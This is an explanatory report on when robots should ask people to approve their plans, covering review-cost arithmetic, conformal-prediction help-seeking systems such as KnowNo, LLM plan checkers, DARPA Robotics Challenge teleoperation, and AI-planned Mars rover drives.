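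A request for approval can also interrupt other work. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success and User Experience* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a computer interrupted people either mid-task or at a natural break. Those interrupted mid-task took longer, made more errors and felt more anxious. A kitchen robot would therefore do better to ask when its user puts the knife down than while they are chopping.

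A user who rejects a good plan has to wait for a new one and read that too, and the new plan may be worse.

### When a review saves more time than it takes

Suppose a share *p* of the robot's plans are bad, and each bad plan that the robot carries out costs *F* seconds to put right. Without review, failures cost *pF* seconds per plan on average. With review, the user spends *r* seconds reading every plan. The user catches a share *h* of the bad ones (the hit rate), and each of these costs a correction of *c* seconds instead of a failure. The user also stops a share *f* of the good ones (the false-alarm rate), at a cost of *a* seconds each. Review saves time overall if

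p × h × (F − c) > r + (1 − p) × f × a

The left side is the time saved by catching bad plans, and the right side is the time spent on reading and false alarms.

Suppose a user takes 12 seconds to read a plan, catches 81 per cent of bad plans, wrongly flags 19 per cent of good ones, and spends 30 seconds on each correction or false alarm. If 5 per cent of plans are bad, reading and false alarms take an average of 12 + 0.95 × 0.19 × 30, or about 17.4 seconds per plan. The user catches a bad plan in about 4 per cent of reviews (0.05 × 0.81), so review saves time only if a failure wastes more than 17.4 ÷ 0.0405 + 30 = 460 seconds, or about seven and a half minutes. If 20 per cent of plans are bad, the threshold falls to a little over two minutes.

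These inputs are illustrative. The reading time and the two rates come from the Baxter experiment alone, and the 30 seconds is an assumption. With a language model that replans as slowly as *SHRIMP*'s, a correction or false alarm might take 100 seconds. The 5 per cent threshold would then be 14 minutes. It would also be about 14 minutes for someone reading at a monitor, who is slower and less accurate, and 16 minutes if each request interrupted the headset user's work for another 20 seconds.

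The same condition gives the share of a robot's plans that must be bad for review to save time. If a failure takes one minute to deal with, as when someone has to pick up an empty plastic cup, that share is about 59 per cent. If it takes an hour, the share is 0.6 per cent.

Some failures in factories also take little time to recover from. In the user study for *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), people assembling a product alongside a robot had more collisions without the headset display. But the robot lost only seconds recovering from each one, in an assembly that took ten minutes or more. Reviewing every movement to save those seconds would make no sense. However, lost time is not a sensible measure of the harm from a collision that could injure somebody.

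### Asking about the doubtful plans

Since review pays sooner when more of the plans are bad, a robot can save its user time by asking only about the plans most likely to be wrong. Suppose it makes 1,000 plans, 50 of them bad, and software flags 200 plans that include 40 of the bad ones. Among the flagged plans, 20 per cent are bad. Using the same figures as before, the total time lost to reading, corrections, false alarms and failures would be:

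| What the user reviews | Minutes lost if a failure costs 5 minutes | Minutes lost if a failure costs an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | 3,000 |
| Every plan | 358 | 881 |
| Only the 200 flagged plans | 159 | 1,127 |

When failures do little harm, reviewing only the plans that the software flags is best, and reviewing every plan is worse than reviewing none. When failures do serious harm, the damage from the ten bad plans that the software didn't flag outweighs the reading time it saved. How often the robot should ask for review therefore depends on the task as well as on the robot's confidence. The same robot might reasonably ask about every pan of hot oil but few empty cups.

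### KnowNo and its guarantee

A language model's own confidence is a poor guide to when to ask, because models often give a high probability to a wrong answer. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this with a system called KnowNo. A user might ask a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo handles the request in four steps:

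1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each letter a probability.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user to choose among them.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep. The researchers collected 400 example requests and labelled the correct option for each. They scored each example as one minus the probability the model gave the correct option. To keep the correct option 85 per cent of the time, the software takes the 341st-lowest score. If that score is 0.93, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.07.

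This works because a new request from the same mix of situations is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401 scores, including its own. The chance that it ranks 341st or lower is at least 341 in 401, or 85 per cent, and in those cases the robot keeps the correct option. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but then the threshold falls, the robot keeps more options and it asks more often.

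An unlucky set of 400 examples could still give a bad threshold, so Ren and colleagues aimed above their target to make the guarantee hold for 99 per cent of the example sets they might have collected. With 400 examples, this means aiming for about 89 per cent to guarantee 85 per cent.

For a plan with several steps, they scored each example by its worst step. The guarantee then covers the whole plan. Separate 85 per cent guarantees for each of three steps could leave only about 61 per cent of plans correct.

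KnowNo was tested on real robots in two tasks. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. In the other, a mobile robot handled deliberately ambiguous requests in an office kitchen. KnowNo was compared with a simpler rule that adds options in order of probability until the total passes a cutoff. This rule was tuned to produce as many correct plans as KnowNo.

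| Task and method | How often the robot asked | Correct plans | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy foods, KnowNo (target 75%) | 58% of steps | 76% | 74% |
| Toy foods, simpler rule | 72% of steps | 76% | 72% |
| Toy foods, never asking | 0 | 41% | 38% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 67% of tasks | 87% | 76% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 81% of tasks | 87% | 75% |
| Kitchen, never asking | 0 | 62% | 51% |

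KnowNo met its targets for correct plans and asked less often than the simpler rule, but 92 per cent of runs in the sorting task still included at least one question, so the user would have had to stay nearby. A similar system would probably ask less in ordinary use today, because ordinary requests would be less ambiguous than these and present language models are much better than the one Ren and colleagues used. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, KnowNo produced the same share of correct kitchen plans but asked more often, in 86 per cent of cases.

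### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the choice of step and assumes that the robot can carry it out. In the kitchen, 87 per cent of the plans were correct but only 76 per cent of the tasks succeeded. The guarantee also assumes that the software has listed every relevant object, and that new requests resemble the examples. Because the guarantee is an average over all requests, the robot could often be wrong about bowls if it were nearly always right about cups.

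Users also have to answer correctly, as the experiments assumed they did. If a user gave the wrong answer to one question in ten, the share of correct kitchen plans could fall by up to 7 percentage points.

KnowNo's rule also ignores the cost of asking a question. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) includes this cost for a robot that has already failed and must either repair the fault using its own diagnosis or ask a person first. It assumes that people answer correctly 80 per cent of the time, unhelpfully 15 per cent and wrongly 5 per cent. In its worked example, the right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. If *p* is the chance that the robot's diagnosis is right, the expected cost is 11 − 10*p* for acting without asking and 6 − 1.5*p* for asking first.

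The robot should therefore ask if its diagnosis is less than 59 per cent likely to be right. If a question costs 1 unit, the threshold rises to 82 per cent, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask. To use this rule, the robot needs a reliable estimate of *p*. Conformal prediction doesn't supply one, because it gives how often the list contains the correct option but not how likely any single option is to be correct.

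### Later systems that ask less

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, tried to reduce the number of questions by changing the language model, whereas KnowNo adjusts only the threshold. *CoFineLLM* trains the model with an extra penalty whenever a wrong option passes the threshold along with the correct one. The researchers tested a small model on simulated grid tasks, such as picking up a key and putting it next to a ball.

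With a 95 per cent target, a model with ordinary training asked for help at 12.7 per cent of steps, and the model with the extra penalty asked at 9.7 per cent. The share of tasks completed without any question rose from 41 to 50 per cent. Questions fell proportionally much more with an 85 per cent target, from 3.7 to 1.0 per cent of steps, and less with a 96 per cent target, from 14.4 to 13.3. The penalty therefore helps least where failures are most serious and the user would want the strictest target. With the 95 per cent target, both models produced correct plans 98.7 per cent of the time, which suggests that some of the questions were unnecessary.

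These tasks had only six possible actions and assumed that every action worked. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped that second assumption. Their robot uses a learned policy, which may be unable to do what the user wants however clearly they say it. The policy generates ten possible movements, another model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. Conformal prediction then decides which descriptions to keep, along with the option "none of the above". The robot has three possible responses:

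- If one result remains, it carries out a movement that leads to it.
- If several remain, it asks the user a question, such as whether the block should go in the left or right hole.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the user to take over the controls, and the software learns from the correction.

A question helps only if the user knows something the robot needs, so distinguishing unclear requests from tasks the robot can't do should prevent pointless questions. In the cup task, asking questions raised success on ambiguous requests by 15 percentage points compared with a version that always picked a movement, although there were only 20 such trials.

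Yuan and colleagues also measured how much of each movement a person had to help with. With their method, the share was 6 per cent for placing a cup in a bin and 5 per cent for inserting a block. It was 10 and 6 per cent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 and 26 per cent when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. They counted each question as a single time step of human effort because answering is easier than steering the arm, but this understates the effort when a question takes several seconds to read and interrupts other work. Their count also leaves out the time people spent watching when they could step in at will, which probably made that method look less demanding than it was.

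When a robot asks for help matters, as well as how often. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot that used a trained predictor of its own uncertainty to decide when to ask succeeded 6.5 percentage points more often than one that asked the same number of times at random. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), Jiang, Paris and colleagues trained a robot on records of when earlier interventions had helped and how well the robot had done on its own. They report fewer unnecessary alerts and better support for novices, without making experts perform worse.

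### Grouping steps, and waiting for a veto

Reviewing several steps together reduces interruptions, though not necessarily reading time. If each request interrupts work for 20 seconds and each step takes 12 seconds to read, reviewing four steps separately takes 128 seconds and reviewing them together takes 68. A grouped review is also more likely to find a problem. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of being bad, about 19 per cent of four-step plans contain at least one bad step.

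None of the studies described so far measured whether people miss more errors when they review steps in groups, but a user who has read three good steps may skim the fourth. A robot can group only the steps that it can plan in advance. If the first cup rolls when the robot puts it down, the approved path for the second may no longer be safe. A VLA won't have computed the second path when the user reviews the plan.

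Under the veto rule, a busy user can let a plan go through without reading it. Someone who reads a random half of the plans halves both the reading time and the number of failures prevented, so a failure must be just as bad as before for review to be worth the time. The veto rule works better if the user can tell which plans deserve attention, for example because the robot plays a sound before moving anything hot or breakable.

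The time limit has a similar trade-off. Suppose a short limit cuts reading time to 6 seconds and the hit rate to 0.6, with the same false-alarm rate. With 5 per cent bad plans, review would then save time overall if each failure wasted more than about 7 minutes. This threshold is slightly lower than before, because the reading time halved while the hit rate fell by only a quarter. But the user would catch 30 of 50 bad plans instead of about 40. A quick look is good enough when the robot is handling plastic cups, but the ten or so extra failures would matter a great deal if it were handling hot oil.

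### Letting software check the plan first

Software can check a plan without using any of the user's time, though the robot may still have to wait. Planning software has long checked for collisions and missed grasps. More recent systems use language models to look for mistakes in the plan's steps.

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) first translates the request into a logical formula. For a request to make tea, the formula might require that the robot eventually heats water, adds tea and serves it. A language model then checks each action in the plan alongside its neighbours, and can keep, move or delete it, or add a missing action before it. In one example, the plan pours the tea twice and never puts a tea bag in the cup, so the model deletes the second pour and adds the missing tea bag step.

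The researchers compared plans for household tasks with reference plans, before and after a language model checked them. The plans came from a very small language model and were poor to begin with. When a version of Anthropic's Claude checked them, the average number of order errors per plan fell from 16.5 to 9.5 and unnecessary actions fell from 9.1 to 8.3, but missing actions barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.2. When the small model checked its own plans, missing actions rose to 11.2.

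The order errors probably overstate both the problem and the improvement. The researchers compared the plans position by position, so one missing step near the beginning makes all the later steps count as out of order. A different but equally good plan also counts as wrong. Order errors rose only to 9.8 without the logical formulas, so the formulas contributed little. The result for missing steps is more useful to a reviewer, because a person reading a list is less likely to notice something that isn't there.

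Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, had one language model, the judge, criticise a plan and another revise it, for up to five rounds. They used 100 recordings of people doing simulated household tasks, 1,408 actions in all, and marked the unnecessary and missing actions by hand. They report the judge's hit rate, which is the share of errors it flagged, and its precision, which is the share of its flags that were right.

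| Judge model | Errors found, one round | Flags that were right, one round | Errors found, repeated rounds | Flags that were right, repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| Hand-written rules | 22% | 71% | – | – |

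The ranges cover the different models that did the revising. The paper's summary reports "up to 90% recall and 100% precision", but no judge achieved both. One judge found 90 per cent of the errors, but about a fifth of its flags were wrong. The judge whose flags were all correct missed about a third of the errors. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance of recall and precision.

The judges were good at spotting an object irrelevant to the task, or a microwave switched off before it was switched on. They tended to miss inefficiencies spread over many steps, such as picking up an object long before using it. They also flagged some necessary steps. When a person set a table with one plate and then another, a judge treated the second plate as a repetition. A robot that accepted this correction would set one place too few, so an automatic repair can introduce an error as well as remove one.

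These judges had only the text of human-made plans, so the figures don't show how well they would check a robot's plan. Newer models would probably do better. In 96.5 per cent of cases the judge had no further objections within three rounds, but the plan could still be wrong.

### When the checker is wrong

*Replanning Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision–Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual–Correction* (Kato, Kiyokawa and colleagues, 2026) puts checks before and after a robot's movement. The robot holds an aluminium frame while a worker attaches a bracket, and the worker can tell it to hold the frame a little more to the left. Ordinary planning software first discards grasps that the arm can't reach safely, which leaves about 15. A vision-language model chooses one of these, and another model checks whether the choice fits the instruction. After the movement, a third check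 compares pictures taken before and after it.

If the check before the movement rejects a choice, the first model tries again, up to three times. Kato and colleagues set this limit because four to six rounds rarely led to a successful correction in simulation. The model mostly proposed the same rejected grasps again, so further rounds took time and added little chance of success. If the third retry also fails, the robot should ask a person.

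In a simulated test of 100 adjustments with o4-mini, an OpenAI model, the robot succeeded 94 per cent of the time with no checks, 100 per cent with only a check before the movement, and 72 per cent with checks before and after it. The check after the movement sometimes reported a failure when the robot had moved correctly, because the change was hard to see in the pictures, and the robot then replanned unnecessarily. On the real robot, where the arm often blocked the camera's view, 10 of 15 adjustments succeeded. Each check had detected all ten planted errors when tested separately, so a checker needs testing on correct results as well as errors to reveal false alarms.

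Both checks raised the success rate of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, from 87 to 94 per cent on a faster, less reliable setting. Its slower setting already succeeded 99 per cent of the time without checks, so they could improve it very little.

The check before the movement took about 13 seconds with o4-mini, roughly as long as a person takes to judge an arm movement. Choosing the grasp and running the check made the worker wait about 30 seconds in total before the frame moved. The wait is worthwhile if the worker can do something else meanwhile, but a worker who is holding up the other end of the frame might prefer to check the grasp personally.

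### Errors that remain for the user

Checkers that read only text miss wrong positions, and no checker can account for objects the cameras missed or preferences it hasn't learned. If the request doesn't specify which bowl to use, a checker can flag the ambiguity but can't resolve it.

A good checker also makes each human review less likely to find anything. If it removed half of the bad plans, 2.5 per cent of the remaining plans would be bad, and a full review would save time overall only if a failure wasted more than about 15 minutes. A narrower question would help, since the user might need only 3 seconds to confirm that the robot should use the plastic bowl. If people caught as many errors this way, the threshold would fall back to about seven and a half minutes. But a user who answers only that question won't notice the robot's elbow passing through a vase.

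## Reviewing plans for robots that are far away

Someone who approves a bad plan in their own kitchen can still press a stop button when the arm heads for the bowl. When the robot is far away, signal delay can make the stop come too late. If an arm moves at 25 centimetres a second and signals take two seconds each way, the operator sees the mistake two seconds late and the stop command takes another two seconds to arrive. The arm moves a metre in that time, even if the operator reacts instantly.

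Over longer distances, nobody can steer or stop the robot in time, so the operator has to find errors before sending the plan. A failure may also be impossible to repair, which makes review worthwhile even when bad plans are rare. NASA's Spirit rover drove into a sand trap on Mars in 2009 and never got out.

### The phantom robot

An operator who steers a distant robot arm by watching delayed video usually has to move it a little, wait to see the result, and move it again. With a round-trip delay of four seconds, a reach that takes five such moves includes 20 seconds of waiting.

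At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), Bejczy, Kim and Venema tried to remove that wait in *The phantom robot* (1990). Their software drew a graphic copy of a PUMA arm over the camera picture of the real one. The operator steered the copy, which responded at once, and the real arm made the same movements after the delay. The team calibrated the drawing against the camera picture, an early form of registration. The same team's NASA technical note, *Predictive Display For Teleoperation With Delay* (1992), adds that the graphics included depth, perspective and lighting cues to make control easier.

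In a preliminary experiment with a simple tapping task, the phantom significantly improved performance when the delay was long and the arm was moving freely. The restriction to free movement matters because the phantom moved over a still picture of the task, so it could show where the arm would be but not how objects would move if the arm hit them. Bejczy and colleagues concluded that general three-dimensional tasks would need two views or a stereoscopic display. Three decades later, users of tablet previews had similar trouble judging depth.

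The operator could not review a movement on the phantom before sending it, because each command went to the real arm as the operator moved the phantom. If the phantom hit something, the operator could send a correction immediately, but it would reach the arm after the bad command, delayed by the operator's reaction time. This is about as good as standing next to the robot with a stop button, and much better than reacting to a delayed picture. To inspect a whole movement first, the operator has to hold the commands back until the preview looks right.

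The same laboratory also used graphics before operation began. In *Graphics Simulation and Training Aids for Advanced Teleoperation*, Kim, Schenker and Bejczy describe displays for planning motions with collision detection and for introducing operators to the controls before they used real hardware.

### Humanoids on a poor connection

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the US Defense Department's research agency, tested remote operation on a course that imitated a disaster site. At the finals in June 2015, each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. The organisers restricted the connection once the robot went through the door. Only a 9,600-baud line, which carries about 1,000 characters a second, stayed open throughout. It could carry joint angles but not live video, so operators often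 worked from old pictures.

Most teams used a virtual robot to plan movements. According to Boston Engineering (2022), which led an independent evaluation of the event for DARPA, 18 of the 20 teams in its study displayed a virtual robot, and 19 displayed a cloud of points measured by the robot's sensors. Operators could pose the virtual robot among the points, plan a movement, and view it from several sides before the real robot moved.

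MIT's team used a program called Director to operate Atlas, a two-legged robot built by Boston Dynamics. Marion, Fallon and colleagues, in *Director*, describe how it broke each task into a list of steps, some for the robot and some for the operator. To pick up a drill, for example:

1. The software finds the drill in the sensor data and fits a virtual model to it.
2. The operator approves the model's position or adjusts it.
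3. The planner computes a reach toward the drill.
4. The operator approves or rejects the planned movement.
5. The robot carries out the movement, and the software then tells the gripper to close.

The operator therefore gives approval twice before the robot acts, once for the drill's position and once for the movement. In the stairs task, the operator only moved the detected positions by about a centimetre.

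When an automatic step often failed during practice, the team replaced it with one of these prompts, usually asking the operator to check the software's estimate of an object's position. They preferred to ask in advance because an operator who gets an unexpected error message has to stop and work out what it means.

Director relied on the operator to spot collisions in manipulation plans. Planning a path around obstacles took 10 to 60 seconds and often produced awkward movements, so the team removed collision constraints from the planner, reasoning that collisions were rare in these tasks. The team had a physics simulator that could predict how a walk would go, but it ran at less than a tenth of real speed, so a 20-second walk would have taken more than three minutes to simulate. They didn't use it during the competition and relied instead on the planner, which produced only movements that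 should keep the robot balanced as long as it didn't touch anything unexpected.

### Errors and time at the challenge

Not counting driving, MIT's robot carried out 79 plans from the automatic sequences over two days and 29 that operators had set up by hand. The team had to interrupt the sequences four times, and each time a person, rather than the software, noticed the problem.

The robot fell once each day, and a preview of the planned movement would probably not have prevented either fall. On the first day, the task list lacked a step to switch off the ankle's throttle control after the drive. The foot ended up in the wrong position, the operators tried to correct it by hand, and the robot fell while getting out of the car. The team had never practised driving and getting out in one run because their laboratory was too small. On the second day, a movement for dropping the drill turned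 the pelvis through 180 degrees, which one part of the software read as −180. This made the robot unstable, and it fell. An operator could have seen the odd twist in a preview, but not how the controller would respond to it.

Watching the robot move may have prevented at least one other fall. While Atlas was crossing the rubble, the operator saw its foot clip a block, triggered a recovery step, and planned two steps by hand before restarting the automatic sequence. An operator on Earth could not intervene this way with a robot on Mars.

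Manual control was slow. The first fall had damaged the right arm, and opening the door took 228 seconds longer that day than on the next. The time to walk through the doorway, which stayed automatic, differed by only one second. The damage accounts for some of the delay, so Marion and colleagues also ran a laboratory test in which one operator turned a valve ten times at each of four levels of automation. More automation gave better results, and the full task sequence also gave more predictable times than manual control. The test didn't compare the sequence with and without approval prompts, so it didn't measure how much time the reviews took.

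Comparing teams gives some evidence that previewing helps. Boston Engineering reports that, among highly trained teams, those that simulated movements before carrying them out were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that didn't. But teams chose their own methods, and a team with the time to build a good simulator probably had other advantages. Among teams with strong technique, those that used simulation completed more tasks but also had more incidents, perhaps because they attempted harder things. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017), the peer-reviewed study behind the evaluation, credits a combination of features, such as displays that merge several sensors' data and a good division of work between operator and robot.

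A simulation built on old data could also mislead. Boston Engineering's evaluators saw robots go through the motions of grasping the valve with the hand beside it, usually when the connection was poor and the virtual scene was out of date. Some teams displayed two virtual robots, one where the robot was now and one where it had been when the last picture arrived, so the operator could judge how far it had moved since. Another team put cameras at the robot's knees, which let the operator compare each planned footstep with the step the robot took. Of the teams using an Atlas, it was the only one whose robot did not fall in the finals.

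That team came from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University. Its members wrote *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues), which draws on voluntary reports from many of the competitors. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task, even though the operators had practised for months. Atkeson and colleagues found that hurrying caused problems for the people, but they found no robot that fell because it moved too fast. Their own operators deliberately took their time and finished the first run with about 30 seconds left of the hour allowed. The team had an interest in finding that hurrying caused problems, but the competitors reported their own errors and had little reason to invent them.

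### Planning a drive on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove along routes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had planned. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe the drives.

Mars was about 362 million kilometres away, so a signal took 20 minutes each way. The second drive covered 246 metres in two and a half hours. At that average speed, the rover would have travelled about 65 metres between sending a picture of a hazard and receiving a command to stop. Human drivers have therefore always planned rover routes in advance, as a series of waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart. Perseverance can steer around obstacles between waypoints by itself, but it can't plan far ahead.

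JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from their years of driving the rover. Claude then analysed high-resolution orbital pictures and ground-slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft, and revised the waypoints. It wrote the route as commands in Rover Markup Language, a programming language made for Mars rovers.

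The engineers ran the commands through their everyday virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. JPL says the check ensured the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic says it predicted the rover's positions and any hazards on the way. It may have done both. The number of variables shows that the check was detailed, but not how good the map of the ground was.

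The engineers then reviewed the routes and made changes that Anthropic calls minor. In the one example Anthropic gives, the route went through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital pictures did, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. JPL said in its release that the routes were made "without the input of human route planners" and that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. By Anthropic's account, people with more pictures improved the routes, so JPL's description may be fair only for the first draft.

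The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, with no reported trouble. Two successful drives are little evidence of reliability, because even if one route in ten were bad, both drives would go well 81 per cent of the time.

Anthropic, which sells the model, reports that the engineers estimate this method will cut route-planning time in half. JPL's release gives no figure for time saved, though one of its engineers hopes such tools will help rovers drive kilometres at a time with less work for operators. Neither Anthropic nor JPL says how many hours a route normally takes, or whether the estimate includes the review. At ten metres per segment, the reviewers had about 45 segments to inspect across the two drives. If the AI drafts routes quickly, checking them will probably take up most of the remaining planning time.

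### What a home user lacks

JPL has a simulator that its engineers know well and use daily. A home user might have one like *SHRIMP*'s, but probably couldn't tell when the simulator was wrong. The Mars drivers also had a second set of pictures that the planner had not used, and with them they found a fault that the AI could not have found. A home user looking at the robot's own camera picture has only the evidence that the robot already used.

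MIT's operators didn't have to remember what to check, because Director prompted them at each doubtful step. The team developed the prompts through long practice on copies of the course and knew the size of nearly every object in advance. That preparation would be harder in a kitchen, which changes every day. The evaluators noted that most of the challenge's interfaces were made for their developers to operate, and Atkeson and colleagues wrote that people and robots won't really be working together until someone can learn to control a robot in minutes.

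Engineers can also take as long as they need to be satisfied with a Mars route, whereas someone who wants a cup of tea may look at the preview for only a few seconds.

A home user standing beside the robot can at least look at the real bowl and stop the arm. Someone approving a robot's plans by phone from work can do neither, and has no team of engineers to help. The robot could make up for some of this by stopping whenever something unexpected happens. Atkeson and colleagues found that freezing their robot when it detected forces that could push it over gave the remote operator enough time to step in and prevent several falls.
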